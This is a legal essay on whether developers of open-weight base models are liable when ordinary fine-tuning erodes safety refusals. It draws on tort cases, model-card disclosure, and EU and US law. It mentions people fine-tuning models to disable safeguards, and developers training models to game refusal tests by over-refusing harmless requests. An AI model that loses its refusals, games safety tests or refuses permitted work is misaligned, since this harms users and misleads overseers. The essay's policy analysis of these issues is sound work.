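The commercial rule is less generous to suppliers, as the *Webb* case shows. Between 1969 and 1979, William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In January 2011 he learned he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that comes from inhaling asbestos fibres.

The pipe came from Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest manufacturer of asbestos products in the United States. One of its suppliers, Special Electric, was a broker that earned a commission by arranging sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, from a South African mining company. Special Electric never handled the material. The recipe for the pipe did not include crocidolite, but Johns-Manville added recycled scraps of other products, so some pipe contained traces of it.

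Webb and his wife sued several companies, including the broker Special Electric, which argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville about asbestos. Johns-Manville had known of the health hazards since the 1930s. It owned one of the world's largest asbestos mines, in Quebec, had its own research department, and did not look to suppliers for advice on safe handling.

The jury found Special Electric liable for negligence and for failing to warn, but not for a defective design. It assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 per cent to Special Electric and 33 per cent to others. The trial judge accepted Special Electric's argument about the expert buyer and so overturned the verdict against it. A divided appeal court disagreed, as did the California Supreme Court in 2016.

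The Supreme Court used the case to adopt the sophisticated intermediary rule formally. Under the rule, a supplier must prove two things:

- It adequately warned the buyer, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
- It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could practically warn users itself. A buyer may keep quiet because a warning would make its product less attractive. But a buyer that is a manufacturer has its own legal duty to warn customers, and the supplier may usually expect it to obey the law, though it can't ignore signs that the buyer won't.

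The court gave the example of a ski-binding maker that relied on a rental shop to protect skiers. The maker knew that its bindings did not release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It told the shop how to recognize and treat those boots but did not warn individual skiers. When a skier was hurt, a California appeal court held in 1990 that the maker had done enough, largely because it had no effective way to reach skiers directly.

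Special Electric had much weaker evidence. Johns-Manville required a warning label on asbestos bags, but a plant supervisor recalled that the crocidolite bags had none until the early 1980s. There was no evidence that Johns-Manville knew crocidolite was especially dangerous, although it plainly knew the dangers of asbestos in general. At least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and it had not put the defence to the jury. Even if it had relied on Johns-Manville, the jury could have found this unreasonable, because a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

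Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed that the broker should lose but thought the new rule too lenient. In an opinion that one colleague joined, she argued that a supplier should either warn its buyer or know that the buyer actually knows of the danger. She reasoned that warning a direct buyer is almost no burden, but a supplier who may assume that the buyer "should" know can stay silent. The buyer could then assume the same about the next company, and so on down the chain.

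She also pointed out that a buyer's expertise can be misleading. Johns-Manville's mine produced chrysotile, a different form of asbestos, and an expert testified that mesothelioma caused only about 0.4 per cent of deaths among Quebec's asbestos miners and millers. The company had not necessarily learned about the other form from its experience with chrysotile.

### Why an adapter is unlike a doctor

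Section 6 covers only products that require a prescription, so a developer that wanted the protection of the medical rule would be asking a court to extend it. The developer would have to show that the reasons for the rule also apply to adapters.

Extending the learned intermediary rule to adapters fails because an adapter makes no judgment about individual users. It tunes a model once for thousands of people. It does not decide whether a particular user should have the health assistant, let alone whether the assistant's weakening refusals pose a special danger to that user. This is closer to mass vaccination than to a doctor's consultation with a patient. The developer could argue that the adapter does exercise judgment about a class of users, for example by making the assistant stricter on questions about medicines, but manufacturers of ordinary products do the same and don't count as learned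 intermediaries.

Adapters also lack the professional duties of a doctor. A doctor needs a licence, must keep up with the drugs they prescribe, and must tell patients about important risks. No profession controls who may tune a language model. An adapter has the ordinary legal duties of a company that sells a product, but the commercial rule already accounts for these.

The developer can't communicate with the assistant's users, while the adapter can. This would also count in the developer's favour, but most component suppliers are in the same position, and in *Webb* it was only one factor in deciding whether reliance was reasonable.

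The analogy fits better if a hospital adapts the model for its doctors, who read each answer before treating anyone and may catch a dangerous dosing schedule. But the doctors would be judging the answer, with no way of knowing how the base model's training had affected the adapted model's refusals. The law is unsettled even here, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers.

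### What an expert adapter knows

The commercial rule fits better, because an adapter is a business that takes a general-purpose material and supplies a finished product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* suggests that defendants may make this kind of argument, pointing to sophisticated users when claimants say that the warnings were inadequate. The developer would have difficulty proving the facts that the rule requires.

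If the developer gave no adequate warning, it would need to prove that the adapter knew, or should have known, of the specific danger. By late 2026, the maker of a health assistant should know that a harmless update can weaken refusals. It can't know how quickly they weaken on this base model unless it tests the model or the developer tells it. Johns-Manville similarly knew about asbestos but perhaps not about crocidolite. The adapter has a better excuse in one respect, because research on crocidolite had been available since the 1960s, while the contents of this model's final window exist only in the developer's records.

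The developer can reasonably answer that the final window mattered less in the running example than the type of asbestos did in Webb. Experts at Webb's trial put the danger of crocidolite at between five and several hundred times that of chrysotile, whereas most of the refusals in the example would have been lost with either final window. A company that knows to expect a loss of that size has reason to test, and the test would have revealed the full loss. A court could therefore decide that the specific danger was the loss of refusals after an update, and that the adapter should have known about it even if it didn't know this model's history.

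I think that answer is persuasive when the complaint is that the adapter failed to test, but less so when the complaint is that it chose the wrong base model. General knowledge would not have helped the adapter choose between two models that performed equally well after safety tuning.

### Relying on a stranger

A developer must also prove that it actually relied on the adapter. If the adapter downloaded an open-weight model anonymously, the developer may not know that the adapter exists. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of such models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them. Under *Webb*, a court may infer reliance from the dealings between two companies, but here the developer and the adapter may have had no dealings.

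A developer that opens its weights to everyone can't reasonably rely on adapters as a class to test the assistants they build. California accepts a similar argument when the expert is the person who gets hurt. In a 2008 case about an air-conditioning technician, the state's highest court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained technicians of a danger generally known in their trade. But technicians with the same certificate have similar training, whereas the people who download a model range from hospitals to hobbyists. A hospital probably has staff who can test an assistant and a legal department that insists on it. A hobbyist who releases a fitness chatbot over a weekend may have neither.

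The developer could find out more about adapters before releasing the weights. It might use a download form to ask who they are, what they plan to build and whether they will test refusals after updates. Adapters could easily lie, but their answers would give the developer some evidence of actual reliance. In *Webb*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye similarly suggested that information technology may help suppliers learn how customers use their materials. But forms make a model less open, and they could also reveal that some adapters are plainly unfit to rely on.

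A commercial relationship makes the defence easier to prove. If Moonshot and Cursor had discussed who would test refusals, for instance, a court could examine what each promised and what the adapter asked. Williams and colleagues suggest that voluntary guidelines could help adapters press base developers for information about risks. A developer that refused such a request would struggle to argue later that it had relied on the adapter to know the risks.

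### Three model cards

If the model card has no warning, as in the running example, the developer's defence depends entirely on what the adapter knew or should have known. If the adapter tested the updated assistant, saw that it refused only 65 of 100 harmful requests and released it anyway, the missing warning probably made no difference. Groban cites drug cases that failed because the doctor already knew of the risk. If the adapter did not test, the developer can argue that any competent company would have tested. Under the Chief Justice's stricter rule, that argument would fail unless the developer knew that this adapter was actually aware of the danger.

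Silence is hardest to defend if the developer's own tests had shown that refusals eroded quickly, because the developer would be claiming that the adapter should have known something the developer had found and not disclosed. Describing the model as a safe foundation for assistants would weaken the defense further, as the salesman's assurances about crocidolite did for Special Electric.

Now suppose the model card has a general notice that fine-tuning may weaken safety. Such notices are easy to write, and many developers already publish similar ones. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often relied on broad disclaimers, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing the tests or the conditions under which safety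 gets worse. More popular models did not have fuller documentation.

The wording of the notice would matter, because an adapter could read "fine-tuning may weaken safety" as a warning about people who deliberately train a model on harmful examples. A supplier would do better to explain that harmless updates can also reduce refusals, and to tell adapters to repeat their refusal tests after every update. Like the binding maker's instructions to the ski shop, that notice would include what the intermediary should do about the danger.

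With that notice, the developer would have a good defence against a claim that it should have told the adapter to retest. The notice would be less adequate if this model lost refusals much faster than others. Similarly, the label that Johns-Manville required on its bags gave only a general caution about asbestos dust, so no one could have learned from it that crocidolite was more dangerous.

The most informative model card would describe the final training window and report the measured erosion of refusals. Lu and colleagues recommend reporting what a model was trained on last along with its scores. But a description of the window alone might not warn anyone. An entry such as "ordinary web text" would not alarm adapters who had not read the paper, and those who had might overestimate the risk, since the effect nearly vanished on the fully trained model.

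A measurement avoids both problems, because it shows how the model behaved whatever the cause. The card in the running example might report that refusals fell from 95 to 65 out of 100 in a standard trial, compared with 73 for a version with a different final window. It would need to name the tests and describe the update. It should also use more than one set of harmful requests, because the losses that Lu and colleagues measured varied widely between sets. A warning that reported only the mildest figure would be misleading even if that figure were accurate.

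This card would satisfy the warning requirement even on the Chief Justice's view. An adapter that then updated its assistant without testing would have ignored a specific danger, and a court would have good reason to blame it for the missing test. The developer would still have to prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the adapter, which remains difficult if the developer does not know who the adapter is. Even a frank model card would not automatically defeat the user's separate claim that the base model's design was defective.

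The gyms are a harder case because they run the last update themselves. If the developer publishes the specific card but the adapter sells the tuned model to the gyms without it, the developer would have done its duty under the medical rule by warning the adapter. Under *Webb*, that would depend on whether the developer could reasonably expect the adapter to pass the warning on. Chae and colleagues note that safety disclosures tend to get separated from a model as people modify and redistribute it, so a developer that knows this can't assume that its card will stay with the weights.

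One proposal is to revise the Apache licence so that the model card replaces the copyright notice. If the revised licence required everyone who redistributed the model to include the card, the developer would have a better reason to expect the warning to reach the gyms. The adapter would also have to add its own test results, because the developer's figures describe a standard assistant rather than the one the gyms bought.

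## Duties to disclose training history

A revised licence could keep the model card attached to the weights, but the card would help adapters only if it contained the right facts. The main disclosure laws in Europe and the United States require developers to publish a good deal about training data, but none clearly requires the developer of an open base model to tell adapters what the model was trained on last or how quickly safety tuning wears off.

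### What an adapter needs to know

The most useful fact to disclose would be how much a model's refusals weaken when it is updated after safety tuning, as measured in a standard trial. A downstream developer could use the result to choose between two models that look equally good after safety tuning.

A description of the training data helps an adapter judge whether the result of that measurement applies to its own plans, but it can't replace the measurement. The description should list the types and sources of text in the order the developer used them. Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same text in opposite orders, and one kept far more of its refusals, but an unordered list of sources would be identical for both. The developer should also identify any repeated or synthetic text and give the size of each stage, which affected how much the final window mattered.

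Known contamination can mean that unintended text, such as dangerous medical advice, slipped into the training data, or that test questions did. Lu and colleagues found that some prompts in the BeaverTails test set overlapped with the sources of their safety text. The safety branch's average advantage was 9.1 points with those prompts included and 8.2 without them. A developer that advertised the higher figure would exaggerate how durable its model's refusals were.

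For the running example, a useful entry in the model card could be this short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 6 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code. About 4 per cent is textbook-style text written by another language model. |
| Final window | 60 billion tokens of filtered web pages, including health forums, each used once. No safety text or sample refusals. |
| Known contamination | 14 test prompts appeared in the web pages. The results below exclude them. |
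| Standard trial | Fine-tuning on 100,000 public examples, including refusals, then a preference update on 60,000 public pairs. Average of three runs. |
| Openly harmful requests refused | 96 per cent before the update, 84 per cent after |
| Less obviously harmful requests refused | 94 per cent before, 46 per cent after |
| Harmless requests refused | 6 per cent before, 5 per cent after |
| Not tested | Repeated updates, continued pretraining, languages other than English |
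| Advice | Repeat refusal tests after every update. Check this page for corrections. |

These figures are invented, but the two results for harmful requests average to the 95 and 65 in the running example. Reporting them separately would show the adapter that a test of only openly harmful requests would miss most of the loss.

The adapter would still have to test its own product. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a similar division, in which the base developer tests its model on standard benchmarks and the adapter tests the modified model in its intended setting. But a base model has no trained refusals, so testing it as released would not reveal how fast refusals added by later tuning erode. The developer would therefore also have to do the trial tuning.

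### What developers publish now

Few open-weight developers disclose nearly this much. Islam and Zaman found little detail about which subjects the data covered, and Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only broad disclaimers.

These gaps make research harder as well. Casper and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on whether filtering dangerous material out of training data makes a model safer. Filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological hazards, but one study found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They note that precise comparisons are difficult, partly because model cards often omit how much data the original developer removed. Developers who adapt these models are unlikely to make better comparisons from the same cards.

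The Allen Institute has shown with Olmo 3 that more openness is possible. But a developer can release weights without releasing data. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that policymakers too often treat openness as a single property, and they give the EU's AI Act as one example.

### What the AI Act requires of an open developer

The AI Act places most of its duties on *providers*, the companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market. It has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording and marks the changes the EU made in July 2026.

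Article 53 gives providers of these models four main duties. They must:

- keep technical documentation to show regulators on request
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The second duty requires documentation that gives the company adapting the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to curate them, but not the order of the data or how the model responds to later training. An adapter could reasonably argue that a model has a limitation if its refusals erode unusually fast. That argument would work best against a developer that had measured the erosion, because one that had never tested for it could say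 it knew of no such limitation.

The documentation that Annex XI requires for regulators would probably reveal more. It must describe the training process and the main design choices, which could include the choice of a final window. But adapters don't receive this documentation.

The developer of an open base model is usually exempt from both documentation duties. The exemption applies if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish any training data to qualify. Regulators therefore lose the right to this documentation for the models that third parties are most likely to modify.

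The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, meaning those whose capabilities or reach could cause widespread harm. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, training a conventional model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. One criterion is reach, which it presumes to be high if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but companies that download weights anonymously don't register.

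### The public summary

The other two duties apply to every open developer, so the public summary is the adapter's most likely source of information about the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required form as a "common minimal baseline". The provider must identify itself and the model, give the overall size of the training data, list the main sources, and explain some of its data processing. The sources include synthetic data, but the provider doesn't have to list them in the order of training or say which came last.

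The reported sizes are also too vague to help someone adapting the model. For text, the provider chooses one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Lu and colleagues' 49-billion-token and 4-trillion-token models would both fall in that range, although the final window clearly affected the first and had almost no effect on the second.

The form has these gaps because it serves a different purpose. According to slides from the Commission's AI Office (2025), the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. A publisher needs to know whether a developer used its books, but rarely cares at what point in training they were used.

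Some models don't have a summary yet, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 (Clifford Chance, 2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains its model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a significant change. A company that updated its model as often as Cursor does would release more than 800 versions in six months.

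### Suppliers to high-risk systems

The strictest duty to inform anyone who adapts a model applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring, or as safety components of some regulated products. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of such a system and the supplier of its AI model to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

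Open-source suppliers of ordinary software tools don't need such an agreement, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. It also allows fines for breaches of this duty. An adapter building a high-risk system could therefore insist on details of the final window if it needed them to show that its system was robust.

It is unclear how this would work for an anonymous download. The developer can't sign an agreement with an adapter it doesn't know about, and an adapter that can't get an agreement may have to choose another model. The rule also comes too late for current products, since it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the rules for regulated products.

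The health and fitness assistant is probably not high-risk if it gives only general advice. It could become high-risk if the adapter sold it as a medical device that needed an outside safety assessment.

Article 25(2) requires the original provider of an AI system to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" to a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. That wording would suit base models well, but the duty covers only complete systems, and a base model without a user interface or similar parts is not one. The original provider can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the gyms put the assistant to a high-risk use, they could perhaps use this rule against the adapter, but the adapter could not use it against the base developer.

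For an open-source model without systemic risk, the duties compare as follows:

| Duty under the AI Act | Who gets the information | Applies to the open developer? | Covers order and final window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators | No | Probably |
| Documentation for system builders | Adapters | No | Not expressly |
| Public training summary | Everyone | Yes | No |
| Agreement with a high-risk provider | That provider | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | If the provider needs it to comply |

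### When an adapter becomes a provider

A developer that modifies a model enough may become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own disclosure duties. The Act does not specify how much modification is enough. The Commission's guidelines use an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

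Hacker and Holweg accept that threshold for its clarity but think it misses important changes, because even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave much worse. They would add a *consequence scan*, a structured check for serious new risks. An adapter that failed either test would count as a provider.

The experiments on final windows support their criticism. In them, web text only about 1 per cent as long as the preceding training undid most of the safety text's protection. Someone adapting a commercial model could do the same and remain far below the one-third threshold.

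A consequence scan might also miss the problem if the adapter looked only at its data. Hacker and Holweg say that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concern, but that hateful or biased data would. The health assistant's preference pairs would look harmless, yet the assistant still lost 30 refusals because of the update. However, Hacker and Holweg treat training on human or AI feedback as a substantial change in most cases, and would require evidence that the risks had not increased. On that view, the preference update could make the adapter a provider, which would then have to run the test it skipped.

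According to the Commission's FAQ, an adapter that becomes a provider reports only the content it used for its own modification. The gyms could read both the adapter's summary and the base developer's and still not learn what the base model was trained on last.

A provider that breaches the Act may face private claims as well as fines. Hacker and Holweg argue that the Act protects individuals, so a breach could support a damages claim in countries such as Germany. But a developer that provides everything a vague form requires does not breach the Act by leaving out the final window.

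### California and Colorado

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to the public in California to publish a high-level summary of their training data, even if the product is free. It has no exemption for open-source models. It also covers companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, so the developer of a base model and a company that fine-tunes it may both have to publish a summary.

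The summary must cover the sources of the data, the types and approximate number of data points, any cleaning or processing, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

The developer must give the date it first used each dataset, which offers a clue to the order of training. If it first used a collection of forum posts a week before training ended, an adapter could infer that the posts came late. But the law does not require the date of last use, so these dates would not reveal whether the final window of training consisted of web text that the developer had been using since the first day. The developer can also give the number of data points as a general range, which may hide how large the final window was.

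AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, although other California laws may allow enforcement. The AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Another Californian law, SB 53, requires transparency reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It deals mainly with catastrophic risks and does not require developers to disclose a model's training history.

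Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closer to giving adapters what they need. As passed, it required the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers a summary of the types of training data and of the system's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. Because the duty covered "reasonably foreseeable" limitations, a developer could not avoid it by never testing. But the Act was aimed at discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care, so it would probably not have covered a fitness chatbot. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the state began work on a replacement before the new date. The 2024 text is therefore safer to treat as a model for future laws than as a current duty.

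### Half-truths in a model card

American tort law can make a developer liable for a misleading model card even if no statute requires disclosure. A company that carelessly gives false information may be liable for physical harm to third parties if someone reasonably acts on the information and the company should have expected this to put those third parties in danger. The injured person need not have read the information. If a base developer falsely claimed that its model kept 90 per cent of its refusals after updates, and the adapter relied on this claim when it released the health assistant, the user could have a claim against the developer.

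A statement can also mislead by omission. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers wrote glowing references for a school administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct they allegedly knew about. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old student alleged that he molested her. The California Supreme Court allowed her misrepresentation claims against the reference writers, reasoning that praise that left out the known complaints could be a misleading half-truth.

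By analogy, a developer could be liable if it advertised a refusal rate of 95 per cent after tuning while hiding its own finding that the rate fell to 65 per cent after an ordinary update. A vague description such as "a strong foundation for assistants" would be harder to challenge, because courts often treat general praise as opinion. The user would also have to show that whoever adapted the model relied on the statement.

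The adapter may want compensation for its own losses, such as the cost of retraining. American courts allow some claims for careless misstatements that cause purely financial loss, but usually only by the people or limited group the speaker meant to guide. That audience is clear when a developer answers an adapter's question by email, but much less certain when the statement appears in a model card that anyone can download, even if the card recommends the model for fine-tuning.

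American law generally does not hold a business liable for staying silent in a deal unless it has a duty to speak, so a developer that publishes half of its test results takes a greater risk of a misrepresentation claim than one that publishes none. Silence may still lead to a product liability claim for failure to warn, but that claim requires a foreseeable risk and proof that the warning would have mattered. A statute requiring every developer to disclose a few specific facts would remove much of the advantage of staying silent.

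### Warnings after release

A developer may discover the problem only after thousands of people have downloaded the model. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), which many American courts follow in some form, a seller can be liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
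- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Suppose the base developer in the running example runs its first erosion trial three months after release and sees a large loss. Adapters could act on a warning by retesting their assistants, using a gentler update or restoring an earlier version. The developer's best defence for not warning them would be that it doesn't know who they are. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, which makes their spread hard to track.

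That defence is weaker than it looks, because the developer can still correct the model card and post a notice on the download page at almost no cost. It can also write to commercial partners and anyone who gave an email address. A court might not expect the developer to trace every copy, but the developer would find it hard to justify leaving a reassuring card online after learning that it was wrong. A warning is also more practical than a recall, since it can help an adapter even if no copies of the weights are removed.

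Hacker and Holweg describe a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions because it had a duty to act once it knew about them. They argue that the same principle applies to developers of language models. The parallel is only partial for open models, because Google could change the suggestions on its own servers, while the developer of an open model can only tell adapters to change their copies.

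### Objections to disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their training history private. The data mix is one of the few things a competitor can't copy from published weights, and a precise recipe for the final window could be worth a lot. However, disclosing the erosion figure would reveal almost nothing about the recipe. Disclosing broad data categories would reveal little more, and those categories would have been enough to distinguish safety text from ordinary web text in the OLMo experiment. If an adapter needed finer details, the developer could supply them under a confidentiality agreement.

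Copyright is a harder problem because a developer that names a collection of pirated novels in its final training window may be giving evidence to the novelists' lawyers. The EU summary and AB 2013 already create some of this exposure, and listing the same sources in order adds only a little to it. But a developer not covered by those laws would take on a new risk by naming its sources. A safety rule could reduce that risk by requiring developers to disclose the category and size of the data in the final window, and leaving the naming of individual works to copyright law.

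Anyone who can pretrain a large model should be able to afford the trial. If every answer in the sample entry's trial were 1,000 tokens long, a single pass through the 100,000 examples and 60,000 pairs would cover about 220 million tokens. Three runs would cover 660 million, roughly 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in pretraining. The trial would take a larger share of the budget for a university group releasing a small experimental model, and such a group may not have kept good records either. It would be sensible to excuse research models from the trial, as long as the card clearly states that nobody has tested how long their safety tuning lasts.

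Even if the figures showed which models are easiest to corrupt, they would give attackers little help, because anyone with the weights can train a model directly on harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Publishing the text in the window calls for more caution than describing it. Lu and colleagues' safety text included unsafe draft replies, and a developer should be able to disclose that it used such material without publishing it.

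The most serious objection is that adapters wouldn't know what to do with the information. This is largely true of the data description alone. Even an expert given a list of sources could not have predicted the effects of the synthetic textbooks in the OLMo experiment, or of the stories about misbehaving AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment. An adapter might reject a good model because its card mentioned toxic text, and developers might respond by writing blander cards.

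The erosion figure is much easier to interpret only if developers all use the same trial. If each developer chose its own tuning data, learning rate and test questions, it could make almost any model look durable by tuning it gently. A standards body or a group of large organizations that adapt base models could set the procedure, keep some of the test questions secret and replace them regularly.

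Developers might still train models specifically to score well on the test. The easiest way to keep a high refusal rate is to produce a model that refuses too much, as the OLMo safety branch tended to do. The sample entry therefore also reports how many harmless requests the model refused.

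## Models given away free, and the European product liability directive

Developers of open-weight models usually publish a licence alongside the model card, and under most of these licences they promise nothing about the model. A developer may argue that it owes nothing because it neither charged for the model nor made any promises about it. This argument often works against someone who adapted the model, but whether it works against an injured user depends on where the user sues and why the developer gave the model away.

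### What an "as is" licence can do

The Apache License 2.0, which covers Trinity-Large-TrueBase, is typical. The developer supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and the recipient accepts the risks of using it. Another clause rules out damages under any legal theory, including negligence, unless the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Under American sales law, the words "as is" can exclude implied warranties. The adapter in the running example would therefore probably recover nothing from the base developer for lost customers or retraining, unless the developer had deliberately misled it.

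The user who ended up in hospital never agreed to the licence, and two companies can't normally sign away a third person's rights. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), the seller of a new product can't use a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury, even if the injured person accepted the disclaimer when buying the product.

The licence can still affect who pays in the end. Apache's terms let an adapter offer its customers a warranty, but only if the adapter agrees to cover any claims made against the original developer because of it. If the adapter promised the gyms that the assistant would keep refusing, and the gyms somehow held the base developer to that promise, the adapter would have to pay. The clause would not protect the developer from a claim that its own model was defective.

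### Free weights in American law

American courts have not settled whether software is a product under strict liability law. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeal court that treated a ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal judge in California who treated some design features of social media as products in 2023. A California state court decided the opposite about social media that year, but let negligence claims continue. The court in *Garcia* treated a chatbot app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app.

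None of these cases involved one company downloading weights that another had trained. The developer could argue that weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it, and the claimant could reply that people download weights only to run them.

Strict liability also applies only to companies in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, whether or not they charge for them. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) includes businesses that provide a product to promote its use or some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan applies this to open releases. A company that rents out processors, for example, may gain from free models because people need processors to run them. He considers it arguable, though not clear, that strict liability applies to a developer that releases its weights for that sort of advantage, and he thinks it almost certainly does not apply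 to one with no commercial motive.

Courts could extend strict liability to every open release, but Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who put a defective free model into a free app would then be liable along with the developer, because the rule covers everyone in the chain of distribution. Courts could exempt hobbyists, but each such exception would make the law less predictable.

Negligence does not depend on a sale or a commercial motive, so even a university that gives a model away normally has to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because jurors would examine what the developer did. Under product liability they would have to compare designs, but nobody designs a model's weights directly, since pretraining finds them by automated trial and error. This objection is only partly convincing for the final window, because the developer chose that text and jurors could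 compare it with an alternative. However, a complaint that the developer never measured how long refusals last fits negligence better, because it concerns the developer's conduct.

The difference can change who has to prove what. Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, once a claimant shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in causing harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove carelessness. The motive for a free release could therefore determine whether the defendant must justify its choice of final window or the claimant must show that the choice was careless.

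### What the new directive covers

The European Union has answered some of these questions in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected it in May 2026.

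A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A base model released in summer 2026 would therefore seem to remain under the old law, even if an adapter downloads it in 2027. An assistant that the adapter launches in 2027 would come under the new law. The adapter could face the new rules for a flaw in the base model, while the base developer faced only the old ones.

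The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, include AI systems but exclude "the mere source code of software" and the content of digital files. A developer might argue that bare weights should be excluded too. That argument is much weaker once an adapter has built the weights into an assistant, because a *component* can be any item, "tangible or intangible".

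If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the component's maker is liable, provided the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The manufacturer is also liable, so the user could claim from either company. Neither can use a contract term to limit what it owes the user.

As under the old directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must now also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The drafters seem to have been thinking of products that learn during use. A base model learns only when someone trains it, but its developer releases it for further training, so a claimant could argue that the same reasoning applies.

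A frank model card would protect the developer less than it might in the United States. According to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The card would still affect what people were entitled to expect, since courts must consider how a company presents its product.

The recitals also state that information is not a product, which is another obstacle for the user. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, a 2021 case under the old directive, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The European Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The adapter would compare the dosing schedule to that advice, so the user would do better, as in America, to base the claim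 on the lost refusals.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files. The adapter cannot use it to recover the cost of lost customers or retraining.

### When a free release is commercial

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer relying on this exclusion must show that its model qualifies as free and open-source and that the release was not commercial.

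The directive's recitals describe free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. They don't explain what counts as a language model's source code. Olmo 3 has a strong claim to qualify because its data and training code are published. The claim is weaker for a model released only as weights, because outsiders can't see what produced it. A developer that kept its final training window secret might therefore find it harder to use the exclusion than one that published everything.

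A university that posts a model and its data for researchers would probably be exempt. The recitals in principle treat free software from non-profit organizations as non-commercial, even when it is posted on an open repository. But the university could lose the exemption by charging for the model or by asking for personal data in return, unless it uses that data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A download form that helps a developer learn who is adapting its model is therefore risky. A form used only to send security fixes should be safe, but one also used to build a marketing list would make the release commercial.

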